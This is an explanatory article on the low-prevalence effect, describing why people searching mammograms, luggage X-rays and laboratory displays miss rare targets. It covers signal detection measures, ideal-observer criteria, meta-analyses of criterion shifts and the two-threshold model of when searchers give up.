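# The low-prevalence effect: why people miss rare targets, and what that means for tests with planted flaws

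## What the effect is and how detection is measured

People miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare than when they are common. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Target prevalence is the share of searched cases that contain what the searcher is looking for, whether a case is a mammogram, a suitcase, a machined part or a piece of software. The effect matters because many high-stakes searches, such as those for cancer in people who feel well or for weapons in luggage, are for rare things. It also complicates tests that measure a checker by planting flaws, since such a test may well contain far more flaws than ordinary work does.

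### The 2005 experiment

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, built an artificial version of baggage screening. Twelve volunteers looked at displays of semi-transparent objects that overlapped on a background of visual noise, roughly as the contents of a bag overlap in an X-ray, and decided whether each display contained a tool. The experimenters varied how often a tool appeared. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when tools appeared in half of the displays, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

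These miss rates are shares of the tools present. At 1% prevalence, each volunteer completed 2,000 trials containing about 20 tools, or about 240 across the group, so a 30% miss rate means each person missed roughly six. In a session of the same length at 50% prevalence, there would be 1,000 tools, and a person with a 7% miss rate would miss 70. When tools are rare, people therefore miss fewer in total but are much more likely to miss any particular one. Rarity also makes each person's miss rate a coarse measure, because with 20 tools, one more miss raises it by five percentage points.

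In an ordinary laboratory search, people take longer to answer "absent" than "present". They look at about half the items on average before finding a target, but have to check nearly all of them to rule one out. At 1% prevalence, the volunteers instead answered "absent" faster than "present", which suggests that some of them stopped looking before they had covered the display.

In a follow-up, Wolfe and his co-authors mixed tools that appeared at different frequencies in the same task. The volunteers missed 11% of the most common tools, 25% of those in between and 52% of the rarest. So people can miss a target because it is rare, even when other targets appear often.

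*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes a similar pattern among radiologists who read mammograms in their normal work. Unlike the laboratory volunteers, these radiologists screen professionally, and their misses can harm people.

### Hits, false alarms and the two numbers behind them

A searcher answers "present" or "absent" for each case. A *hit* is a "present" answer to a case that contains a target, and a *miss* is an "absent" answer to such a case. The hit rate and the miss rate are shares of the cases with a target, so they add up to 100%. A *false alarm* is a "present" answer to a case without a target, and the false-alarm rate is the share of target-free cases that get a "present" answer. Overall accuracy is nearly useless when targets are rare, because at 1% prevalence someone who answers "absent" every time without looking is right on 99%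 of cases.

The hit rate alone is not enough either, because it can fall for different reasons. The searcher may have become worse at telling targets from everything else, or may see just as well as before but have grown more reluctant to say "present". The first problem would call for better images and the second perhaps for different instructions or incentives, but the hit rate can't show which problem it is. *Beyond detection rate*, a 2025 paper on sustained attention, criticizes research that reports only detection rates for this reason.

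Signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in a 1966 book, separates the two possibilities. In the theory, each case gives the searcher some amount of evidence for a target. Cases with a target give more on average, but the amounts vary and the two groups overlap, so some bags without a target look more suspicious than some bags with one. In the simplest version, the evidence in each group follows a bell curve, and the two curves have the same width. The searcher picks a cutoff and says "present" whenever the evidence exceeds it.

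*Discriminability*, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, written c, is the position of the cutoff, measured from the point midway between the peaks. A positive c means a searcher who leans towards "absent". Both come from the two observed rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

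The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

A hypothetical searcher has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% when targets are common. The z values are 1.28 and −1.28, so d′ = 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 and c = 0, meaning the cutoff is exactly midway. When targets become rare, the searcher's hit rate drops to 75% and the false-alarm rate to 3%. The z values are now 0.67 and −1.88, so d′ = 0.67 + 1.88, which is still 2.56 when calculated from the unrounded z values, but c has risen to 0.60. The searcher now misses 25% of targets instead of 10%, but can still tell targets from non-targets as well as before.

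If the hit rate had dropped to 75% while false alarms stayed at 10%, d′ would have fallen to 1.96, and we would conclude that the searcher's evidence had got worse. The change in false alarms distinguishes weaker evidence from a shift in the criterion. Wolfe reports that in the 2005 experiment false alarms fell as misses rose, which is the pattern a criterion shift produces.

The formulas give an infinite z value for a searcher with no false alarms or no misses. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of experiments on prevalence, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) followed the common convention of replacing a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials behind the rate. The convention is reasonable, but it can distort comparisons here because low-prevalence experiments have few targets and many target-free cases.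 A person with no false alarms gets a z value of −2.58 if there were 100 target-free cases and −3.48 if there were 1,980. That difference alone adds 0.9 to d′. Small changes in d′ between a common-target and a rare-target condition are therefore somewhat suspect when false alarms are close to zero.

### The ROC curve

If a searcher's discriminability stays constant while the cutoff is relaxed, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate rise together. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible cutoff. Guessing gives a straight diagonal, and better discriminability bows the curve towards the top left corner. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with a target gives more evidence of a target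 than a randomly chosen case without one.

The hypothetical searcher's two results, a 90% hit rate with 10% false alarms and a 75% hit rate with 3% false alarms, lie on the same ROC curve, with an AUC of about 0.97. If rarity only moves the cutoff, a study that reports only the AUC will show no effect of prevalence, even if people miss many more targets.

Wolfe points out that "sensitivity" usually means d′ in psychology and the hit rate in medicine. A psychologist who writes that rarity leaves sensitivity unchanged and a radiologist who writes that rarity lowers it may therefore be describing the same data. The terms "discriminability" and "hit rate" avoid this confusion. Medicine's "specificity" is 100% minus the false-alarm rate. A real case may also contain more than one thing to find, which complicates scoring. Wolfe gives the example of a cytologist, a specialist who examines cells,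 reading a cervical smear with many thousands of cells. She may correctly mark one abnormal cluster, overlook another and mark a third that is harmless, which makes a hit, a miss and a false alarm on a single slide. For such tasks, statisticians have built variants of the ROC curve that plot the number of false alarms on the horizontal axis instead of their rate.

### Rare targets also make positive answers less trustworthy

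The low-prevalence effect is easy to confuse with an arithmetic consequence of rarity. If targets become rarer while a searcher's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay fixed, a larger share of the "present" answers will be wrong, because there are fewer targets to produce hits and more target-free cases to produce false alarms. This happens without any change in the searcher. It also happens with blood tests and smoke detectors, so it doesn't depend on boredom or expectations.

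The low-prevalence effect is a change in the hit rate itself. The invented searcher's numbers, applied to 10,000 cases, show how differently the two behave:

| Target prevalence | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Targets found | Targets missed | False alarms | Share of "present" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 4,500 | 500 | 500 | 90% |
| 1%, searcher unchanged | 90% | 10% | 90 | 10 | 990 | 8% |
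| 1%, searcher more reluctant | 75% | 3% | 75 | 25 | 297 | 20% |

If targets become rarer and the searcher doesn't change, the searcher still finds nine targets in ten, but the share of "present" answers that are correct falls from 90% to 8% because of the lower base rate. If the searcher also becomes more reluctant to answer "present", that share is 20% instead of 8% and total errors fall from 1,000 to 322, but missed targets rise from 10 to 25. The low-prevalence effect can therefore make a searcher look better on most of the figures a manager would see, because only the misses get worse and they are the hardest errors to count outside an experiment.

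When 11 out of 12 alarms are false, a searcher also has a good reason to demand more evidence before raising one. Whether that is the right choice depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, and in cancer screening or airport security the two are far from equally harmful.

### From radar watches to X-rays

Researchers were studying missed rare signals long before 2005. According to the 2025 review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth accepted a commission in 1943 to find out why air force operators were missing German submarines on airborne radar. For his experiments, he built an unmarked clock face with a single hand that moved in small equal steps and occasionally made a larger jump. People watched it for two hours and reported the larger jumps. Their detections fell by 10 to 15% in the first half hour, then kept falling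 more slowly.

This "vigilance decrement" is a decline over time on the job, which is different from an effect of rarity. Showing an effect of rarity requires varying how often the signal comes. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) did that in *Signal Probability and Vigilance*, giving a 40-minute visual task to five separate groups with signal probabilities of 2%, 6%, 18%, 24% or 36%. The groups with more frequent signals detected a larger percentage of them and also made more false reports. Baddeley and Colquhoun concluded that signal probability affected the criterion rather than the ability to detect. This is the low-prevalence effect in outline, reported 36 years before the artificial baggage task.

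Researchers found it harder to agree about the decline over time. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory showed people a flash every 3.5 seconds and asked them to pick out slightly brighter ones, which came between one and about 3.5 times a minute. They reported in 1965 that d′ did not fall at all during a watch, whereas Mackworth and Taylor had found that it fell consistently. Broadbent and Gregory suggested that d′ might drop only in tasks that strain the senses. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of the field's first 75 years, calls this highly unlikely, because d′ had declined in tasks both easier and harder than theirs. Although d′ and c are separate quantities in the theory, experimenters can still disagree about which one changed.

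In medicine, the radiologist Harold Kundel argued from theory and past readings that low prevalence could bias radiologists' decisions and make their hit rates and false-alarm rates hard to interpret. According to Caruso and colleagues, later laboratory studies with radiologists had mixed results. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) credits radiology with raising the concern first and Wolfe's group with first exploring it in the psychology of visual search.

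Vigilance researchers had already found a similar effect, but the 2005 result was news mainly because it showed that rarity does harm even when the target stays in plain view. In a vigilance task, a radar blip or a brighter flash appears only for a moment, and someone whose attention lapses then has no second chance to see it. A mammogram or an X-ray of a bag stays on the screen until the searcher decides to move on, which ought to help because the searcher can look again. However, having to decide when to give up also introduces a source of error that vigilance tasks lack.

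### How rare real targets are

According to figures Wolfe cites, screening mammography in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, a target prevalence of 0.3 to 0.4%. Other sources give slightly different values, and some measure something else. For example, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives 0.115% for Australia, but that is the incidence of breast cancer (the rate of new diagnoses in a population), not the share of screening images that contain a cancer.

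A particular sign of cancer can be rarer still. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms, according to *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*. That study used data from millions of trials of Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in simulated luggage. Of the game's 78 forbidden items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found 27% of these when they appeared, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare items were different objects from the common ones, so some of that 65-point gap could come from how hard each object is to recognise.

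Laboratory experiments seldom use a prevalence below 1%. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, most of the "low" conditions had a target in 2 to 5% of trials. Lower rates are impractical because they require too many trials. At 0.3% prevalence, an experimenter needs more than 6,000 trials to show one person 20 targets. Wolfe notes that a radiologist might read thousands of cases in a year, but could not read that many in an afternoon.

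Clinics and airports have the thousands of cases, but every measure above, from the hit rate to the AUC, also requires knowing which cases contain a target. When a clinic misses a patient's cancer, nobody may learn of the error at the time. To measure the hit rate in routine work, researchers must either wait for missed cases to come to light or slip in cases whose contents they already know.

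## How rarity raises the threshold for reporting a target

It can be sensible to demand more evidence for something rare. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* points out that a light brown, furry shape deserves a long look on the Serengeti, where it could be a lion, but that nobody in Minneapolis or Munich should put much effort into checking for lions. Signal detection theory specifies exactly how much evidence an ideal observer would demand, given the prevalence and how bad misses and false alarms are. We can then compare this criterion with what people do.

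### The best criterion for an ideal observer

Each case gives the observer some amount of evidence, x. The *likelihood ratio* at x is how many times more probable that evidence is if the case contains a target than if it doesn't. Let p be the target prevalence, and suppose correct answers carry no penalty.

Before looking, the odds that a case contains a target are p/(1 − p). After looking, they are p/(1 − p) multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Answering "absent" risks a miss and answering "present" risks a false alarm, so "present" is the cheaper answer whenever the odds of a target, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranged, the rule is to report a target when

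likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The first bracket rises as targets get rarer, from 1 at 50% prevalence to 9 at 10% and 99 at 1%. If both errors are equally bad, an observer at 1% prevalence should report a target only when the evidence is more than 99 times as probable with a target as without one.

Turning this into a value of c takes one more step. In the simplest version of the theory, the two bell curves have the same width and their peaks lie d′/2 either side of the midpoint. The height of each curve depends on the squared distance from its peak, and when we divide one height by the other and take the natural logarithm, everything cancels except d′ × x. The best criterion is the x at which this equals the logarithm of the required likelihood ratio:

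c = ln(required likelihood ratio) / d′

The hit rate is the share of the target curve above c, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the other curve above c. For an observer with d′ = 2 and equal costs at 10% prevalence, the required ratio is 9, ln 9 is 2.20 and c is 1.10. The peak of the target curve is at 1.00, so the criterion lies just beyond it and the observer reports slightly fewer than half of the targets. The same calculation for other conditions gives:

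| Target prevalence | Cost of a miss | Required likelihood ratio | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | same as a false alarm | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | same as a false alarm | 9 | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | same as a false alarm | 99 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10 times a false alarm | 9.9 | 1.15 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 times a false alarm | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |

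The observer in the third row is never bored or careless, but still misses 90% of the targets. In 10,000 cases, that observer makes about 95 errors (90 misses and five false alarms). Keeping the criterion at zero would produce nearly 1,600 errors, almost all false alarms. Someone who answered "absent" every time without looking would make 100 errors, so if every error counted the same, a search this difficult for a target this rare would hardly be worth doing.

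Rarity raises the threshold less when the evidence is better, because d′ is in the denominator. With d′ = 4 instead of 2, the ideal observer with equal costs finds 98% of targets at 50% prevalence and still finds 80% at 1%. Rarity should therefore reduce detection most in hard searches, where many targets look much like harmless objects.

### When the shift is rational and when it does harm

In the last row of the table, a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which exactly offsets the rarity of the target. The ideal observer then goes back to finding 84% of targets, with a 16% false alarm rate. At the 0.3 to 0.4% prevalence that Wolfe cites for screening mammography, a miss would have to be roughly 250 to 330 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the same criterion. Whether it is that bad depends on how much a delayed diagnosis harms a woman with cancer and how much worry and further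 testing a false alarm causes a woman without it, which the theory doesn't specify.

In breast screening, radiologists clearly treat a miss as worse than a false alarm, and they accept many false alarms to find a cancer. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) gives illustrative figures of 0.5% for screening images that show cancer and 5 to 10% for cases with findings suspicious enough to need more testing. At 0.5% prevalence, an ideal observer with d′ = 2 who gave the two errors equal weight would send about four women in 10,000 for more tests, rather than 500 to 1,000. Radiologists could still be too reluctant to call for more tests, because a criterion far below that ideal may still be higher than the harm of a missed cancer would justify.

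*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that clinicians missed cancers at 1% prevalence that they found at 50%, but it also describes caution about very rare events as probably adaptive in most natural circumstances. Wolfe made the same point in *Cancer's rarity may lead to mammography misses*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. He said that people should be reluctant to claim they have seen a UFO, Elvis or an ivory-billed woodpecker, but that this ingrained behaviour may be counterproductive in mammography. Dismissing a genuine tumour may delay someone's treatment, which is more serious than missing a remarkable bird sighting.

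If people weighed costs according to the formula, making a rare target more valuable should offset its rarity. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, tested this by having people search for several targets that appeared at different rates. Unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, but prevalence had a stronger influence. This is consistent with people responding to costs, but incompletely. However, the experiment doesn't isolate changes in the criterion, because people searching for several targets can also respond to a reward by looking for the valuable one first.

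### The luggage experiments and the size of the shift

The artificial baggage task of 2005 produced too few false alarms to calculate d′ and c reliably. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) therefore used a harder task with simulated X-ray images of luggage, in which volunteers made enough misses and false alarms to analyse both. The volunteers missed 20% of targets when half the bags contained one and 46% when only 2% did. False alarms fell as misses rose, and d′ changed little.

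The volunteers had become more reluctant to answer "present", but less so than an ideal observer would have. If d′ is constant, c rises by as much as the z value of the hit rate falls. The hit rate fell from 80% to 54%, which lowers z from 0.84 to 0.10, so c rose by about 0.74. For an ideal observer who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, a drop in prevalence from 50% to 2% raises the required likelihood ratio from 1 to 49. It raises c by ln 49/d′, which is 1.95 if d′ is 2 and 1.30 if d′ is 3. A rise of 0.74 would be the full ideal shift only if d′ were above 5. With a d′ that high and an 80% hit rate, the volunteers would have raised false alarms on only about five target-free bags in a million, and they raised far more than that.

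*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, which tested 141 people, allows a more direct comparison because it gives both hit and false-alarm rates. When prevalence fell from 50% to 10%, the average hit rate fell from 58% to 40% and the average false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.4%. With these averages, the formulas give a rise in c from 0.93 to 1.45, or 0.53 before rounding. Their d′ was 2.26 at 50% prevalence and 2.40 at 10%, for which the ideal rise in c is about 0.94. These values are rough because they come from group averages, but people appear to have made a little over half of the ideal adjustment.

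In this experiment, people raised their criterion less than an ideal observer would when targets became rare, but they still missed more targets. Their c was already 0.93 at 50% prevalence, where the equal-cost ideal is zero, and they remained more reluctant than the ideal at 10%. At that prevalence, an ideal observer with their d′ would have found about 61% of the targets, while they found 40%. The formula assumes that an observer has taken in all the evidence in the image. People searching a cluttered display may never look at the target, and then they answer "absent" even if they would have needed little evidence to report it. The measured c combines these misses with real reluctance to report.

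### What the pooled experiments show

The result of a single experiment could depend on its particular display or group of volunteers, so Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in July 2026. They included searches in which the same study tested both a low prevalence, between 1 and 30%, and a medium one, between 40 and 60%. They expressed each change in c or d′ as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. A g of 1 is therefore a difference of one standard deviation, not a change of 1 in c, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 0.53 and 0.74 above.

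Each difference is the medium-prevalence value minus the low-prevalence value. Since c is higher when targets are rare, the usual shift towards answering "absent" gives a negative difference. A positive difference in d′ means that people discriminated better when targets were more common.

The pooled change in the criterion was g = −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), which is very large by the standards of psychology. The effect varied a lot between studies, and about 64% of that variation came from real differences between them rather than from sampling error. The prediction interval, which estimates where the effect in a new study would fall, runs from −3.50 to −0.10. So we should expect people in another experiment to become more reluctant to report a target when targets become rare, but the shift could be anywhere from barely noticeable to nearly twice the pooled estimate.

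The pooled change in d′ was g = 0.13, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37. This is not statistically significant, but it doesn't rule out a change, because the interval includes a loss of discriminability of about a third of a standard deviation. The prediction interval runs from −0.66 to 0.92, so there may be a real loss in some tasks. Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, found lower d′ at low and middle prevalence than at high prevalence, although the criterion changed far more. Wolfe's 2022 description of the low-prevalence effect as "largely, but not entirely" a criterion shift seems about right.

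A stable d′ is also weaker evidence that discriminability is unchanged if the two bell curves have different widths. Suppose the evidence from cases with a target is spread 1.67 times as widely as the evidence from other cases. An observer who then becomes stricter, so that false alarms fall from 16% to 2%, will appear to gain about 0.4 in d′ under the standard formula, although the evidence has not changed. A real loss of discriminability could cancel this artificial gain and leave d′ looking constant. Small differences in d′ in either direction are therefore doubtful, but there is little reason to doubt the much larger change in c.

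#### How far to trust the size of the effect

The smaller and less precise studies in the meta-analysis tended to report larger criterion shifts. Egger's test, which checks for this pattern, was significant for the criterion (p = 0.013) but not for d′. The cause may be publication bias, where small studies with weak results stayed unpublished, and −1.80 would then overstate the shift. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the studies are a more likely cause, and that unpublished null results would be unlikely to overturn an effect this large.

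They are probably right about the direction of the effect, but their argument gives much less support for its exact size. Egger's test also needs to be interpreted with caution because the standard error of Hedges' g grows with g. This automatically makes large effects look less precise, which alone can produce some of the pattern. Both explanations could be true, and we can't determine from I² and Egger's test how much each contributes.

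The analysis left out more than half of the about 140 eligible comparisons because the original papers had not reported enough to calculate c and d′. If those comparisons resembled the rest, leaving them out only makes the estimates less precise, but the average would be too high if researchers reported signal detection measures more fully when they had found a clear criterion shift. Caruso and colleagues also treated the conditions as separate groups when the same people had done both and the correlation between their scores was unknown, which they say underestimated the effect.

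#### What makes the shift larger

Caruso and colleagues ran 24 regressions to explain the variation, and two gave significant results. In one, trial-level feedback enlarged the criterion shift by 0.97 in units of g, compared with no feedback. The confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86, so the extra shift could be small or as large as the average effect. About one of 24 tests should be significant by chance, but feedback was the meta-analysis's main hypothesis, and separate experiments support that hypothesis. Feedback probably matters because it repeatedly confirms that targets are rare. Most screeners and radiologists don't learn after each case whether they were right, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the criterion shift in routine work.

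The other significant result was that larger gaps in prevalence went with larger shifts, by about 0.05 in g for each percentage point. This supports a gradual response to rarity rather than a sudden change once targets become rare. It is much less useful for estimating the shift at the prevalences found in clinics. In the formula for the ideal observer, halving prevalence from 2% to 1% raises the logarithm of the required ratio by 0.70, about as much as going from 50% to 33%. If the shift instead grows by a fixed amount per percentage point, the step from 2% to 1% has almost no effect. Most of the pooled low-prevalence conditions lay between 2% and 5%, which is too narrow a range to show which description fits people better.

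Todd Horowitz, a co-author of the 2005 and 2007 experiments, published an earlier meta-analysis in 2017, *Prevalence in visual search*, based on 37 effects from 13 publications. He too found that rarity changed the criterion rather than d′, and that professional expertise made no reliable difference. The agreement is reassuring, but the two analyses are not independent, since seven of his 13 publications are also in the 2026 one. Horowitz found smaller criterion shifts for simulated baggage and larger ones for simple shapes, whereas Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between image types. However, Caruso and colleagues had too little data on shapes for a trustworthy comparison, and they could not obtain data from all of his studies. They also adjusted for the tendency of effects from the same publication to resemble each other, which Horowitz did not describe doing.

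Some experiments have found that people become more willing to report a target when it is rare. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts diagnosing fractures were more willing to answer "present" when fractures were common, as expected, but novices were more willing when fractures were rare. Prevalence did not affect d′ in either group. The evidence for this reversal is fairly weak, because the difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.04) and accounted for about 3% of the variation. David Levari and colleagues had reported a similar reversal in a simple categorization task in 2018. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that whether people got feedback helps to explain such conflicting results. People therefore normally adopt a higher criterion for rare targets in visual search, but they don't do so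 in every kind of judgement.

### Why an unchanged d′ does not make the misses harmless

When rarity leaves d′ unchanged, searchers distinguish targets from non-targets as well as before, but they can still miss many more targets. In the table of ideal observers, d′ is 2 in every row while the hit rate ranges from 10% to 84%. The measure combines the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into a single number without accounting for which error matters more. The two rates describe different groups of people, so a person whose tumour goes unreported gains nothing from the false alarms that others are spared.

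Misses caused by a criterion shift are in some ways more frustrating than those caused by weak evidence, because the searcher could in principle have found some of the targets with the same images and eyesight by accepting weaker evidence. How many false alarms this would add depends on the task. For the observer with d′ = 2 at 1% prevalence, lowering c from 1.15 to 0 leads to about 40 more targets found in 10,000 cases and about 1,410 more false alarms, or 35 for each extra target. An airport might accept 35 extra bag searches to find one more bomb, but a hospital would hesitate if each false alarm led to surgery.

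For the same reason, a high d′ on a test with many targets doesn't guarantee a high hit rate in work where targets are rare. Suppose an employer tests screeners at 50% prevalence and finds an 84% hit rate with 16% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 2. If their d′ stays the same in a job with 1% prevalence, their hit rate could still be anywhere between 10% and 84%, even if they use the ideal criterion for one of the cost ratios in the table. The employer needs to know the criterion the screeners use on the job, which a test at 50% prevalence doesn't measure.

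Searchers' criteria can move back. Wolfe and colleagues found that people were more willing to answer "present" after short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. But c is calculated from hits and false alarms, so it doesn't show how the searcher arrived at them. A person who examines every object and demands strong evidence will have few of both, but a person who stops halfway through may too. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look directly at fewer objects in each image as prevalence falls. Wolfe and his colleagues therefore proposed separate thresholds for reporting a target and for giving up the search. Lowering the reporting threshold can recover only weapons that a screener saw and dismissed.

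## How rarity makes people stop searching sooner, and what else causes the misses

Someone checking a suitcase looks at a shoe, then a charger, and after each object must decide whether to keep searching. The simple version of signal detection theory leaves out that decision, because it treats each case as one judgement about one amount of evidence.

### The two-threshold model

*Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) proposes a model with one threshold for accepting an object as a target and another for giving up. The searcher picks an object, usually one that shares some features with the target. If the evidence that it is a target reaches the acceptance threshold, the searcher answers "present" and stops. Otherwise the searcher moves on to another object. A signal to quit grows during the search, and when it reaches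 the quitting threshold, the searcher answers "absent". When targets are rare, people raise the acceptance threshold. They also lower the quitting threshold, so they give up after checking fewer objects.

A searcher in this model finds a target only by reaching it before giving up and then accepting it:

hit rate = share of targets examined × share of examined targets accepted

Suppose a screener checks all 20 objects in each bag, recognises 90% of the weapons she looks at and mistakes 0.5% of harmless objects for weapons. Her hit rate is 90%, and her false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 9.5%, because a bag with no weapon gives her 20 chances to raise a false alarm. She then starts giving up after 15 objects, taken in no particular order, but judges each one as before. Her hit rate drops to 75% × 90%, or 67.5%, and her false-alarm rate to 7.2%. The standard formulas now give a c of 0.50 instead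 of about zero and a d′ of 1.91 instead of 2.59, so she appears more reluctant to report weapons and worse at recognising them, although she has only stopped searching sooner.

Early stopping alone therefore fits the pooled experiments badly, because they show a large change in c and little or no change in d′. It fits better when combined with a stricter criterion. If the screener also flags only 78% of the weapons she looks at and 0.1% of the harmless objects, c rises to about 1 and d′ recovers to about 2.4. Stopping early would also cause fewer misses if the searcher checked the most suspicious objects first instead of checking at random.

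### When almost every bag contains a target

People answer "absent" faster when targets are rare, so they may miss more targets because they are trading accuracy for speed. Someone who gives the same answer 98 times in 100 could start giving it quickly and carelessly.

Wolfe and Van Wert tested this with a simulated baggage search in which 98% of the bags contained a target, so "present" was the usual answer. If people rush whichever answer they give most often, they should have answered "present" faster than usual. Their "present" answers were no faster, but their rare "absent" answers became much slower. They also made many more false alarms, the opposite error to missing rare targets.

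The two-threshold model predicts this, but a simple trade of accuracy for speed doesn't. When nearly every bag contains a weapon, people lower the criterion and accept more harmless objects as weapons. They also raise the quitting threshold, so they search for a long time before answering "absent". How long it takes to find a weapon depends mainly on where it is and how well it is hidden, so "present" answers take about as long as before. In a second experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert raised and lowered prevalence in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time taken to answer "absent" followed the wave, while d′ and the time taken to answer "present" did not.

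The model probably leaves out one source of false alarms. In it, everyone who gives up without finding a target answers "absent", but a person who knows that nearly every bag contains a weapon might well guess "present". *Prevalence-Based Decisions Undermine Visual Search* (2013) describes an experiment in which people could click on a target or, if they hadn't seen one, press a separate "present" button. They used the button more in difficult searches and when targets were common. Some of the false alarms at 98% prevalence may therefore have been educated guesses. Chan and Chan (2022), in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, found that target frequency had no effect on false alarms in a search that was not divided into trials, and they suggest that people guess this way only when there are separate trials. Guessing matters less when targets are rare, because the educated guess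 is then "absent", which is already the answer in the model.

People adjust the quitting threshold in response to more than prevalence. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* tracked people's eye movements and added a target to the display, without their noticing, after either two or four seconds, to control how soon they could find it. In one experiment, people who could find targets after two seconds gave up on target-free displays more than three seconds sooner than people in a control experiment, a drop of 25%. They also looked at fewer objects before giving up than people whose targets appeared after four seconds. People seem to learn how long a successful search takes and stop when a search has run well past that.

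### Hasty key presses

A searcher may also notice the target a moment too late. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people often press "absent" out of habit and then realise that they saw a target. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among 3 to 18 non-overlapping greyscale photographs of things like toys, birds and fruit. Ten could reverse their last answer by pressing a key during the next trial, and the other ten could not. Nobody received feedback.

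| Target prevalence | Miss rate without a correction key | Miss rate with the key, before corrections | Miss rate with the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

At 2% prevalence, the ten people with the key saw 200 targets between them. They missed about 54 at first but corrected about 34 of those misses. Even the volunteers without a key slowed down after missing a rare target, which suggests they sometimes knew they had made a mistake.

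In Fleck and Mitroff's study, people who could correct themselves still missed targets two and a half times as often at 2% prevalence as at 50%, even after their corrections. The difference was not statistically significant, but the group had only ten people, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Fleck and Mitroff therefore go further than their data when they conclude that prevalence does not influence errors when people can correct themselves.

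Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009), in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, gave people the same chance to correct themselves in a harder search through simulated X-ray images of luggage, and the low-prevalence effect persisted. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites this result and another failure to replicate Fleck and Mitroff's result. It also points out that Mitroff later reported a low-prevalence effect, but this is a weak argument, because Fleck and Mitroff had never denied that people miss rare targets when they can't correct themselves.

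Both results can be true because a correction key helps only people who know they have made a mistake. A hammer on a white background is easy to recognise, so someone may notice it just after pressing the wrong key. Someone searching a cluttered bag may never have looked at the weapon, or may have mistaken it for something harmless, and in either case has no reason to press the correction key. Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that hasty responses explain many misses in radiology, where readers typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Baggage screeners spend about three to five seconds on an image, which is much closer to the pace of the experiment.

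Slowing people down doesn't necessarily help either. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers "speeding tickets" for answering too fast in the luggage task. The volunteers took longer to answer "absent" but missed just as many targets. They may not have spent the extra time searching. Fleck and Mitroff objected that watching the clock may have distracted people, or that people may have put off starting the search. People may also have decided "absent", stopped looking and waited until they could answer without a penalty.

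### Targets never looked at and targets looked at but rejected

An eye tracker can separate two kinds of miss by recording where a person's gaze lands. In a *search error*, the person never looks at the target. In an *identification error*, the person looks at it and still answers "absent". Lowering the quitting threshold should produce more search errors, and raising the criterion should produce more identification errors.

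Peltier and Becker (2016), in *Decision processes in visual search as a function of target prevalence*, found that 76% of misses at 10% prevalence were search errors, meaning that people never looked at the target. When targets were rare, people also spent less time looking at each harmless object and more time looking at each target, as if they expected every object to be harmless and needed longer to decide otherwise. Rarity therefore affected both decisions in the two-threshold model.

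The 76% is a share of all the misses at 10% prevalence, not just the extra misses caused by rarity, because people overlook some targets even when targets are common. To find out how much of the low-prevalence effect comes from early stopping, we would have to compare both kinds of error at both prevalences.

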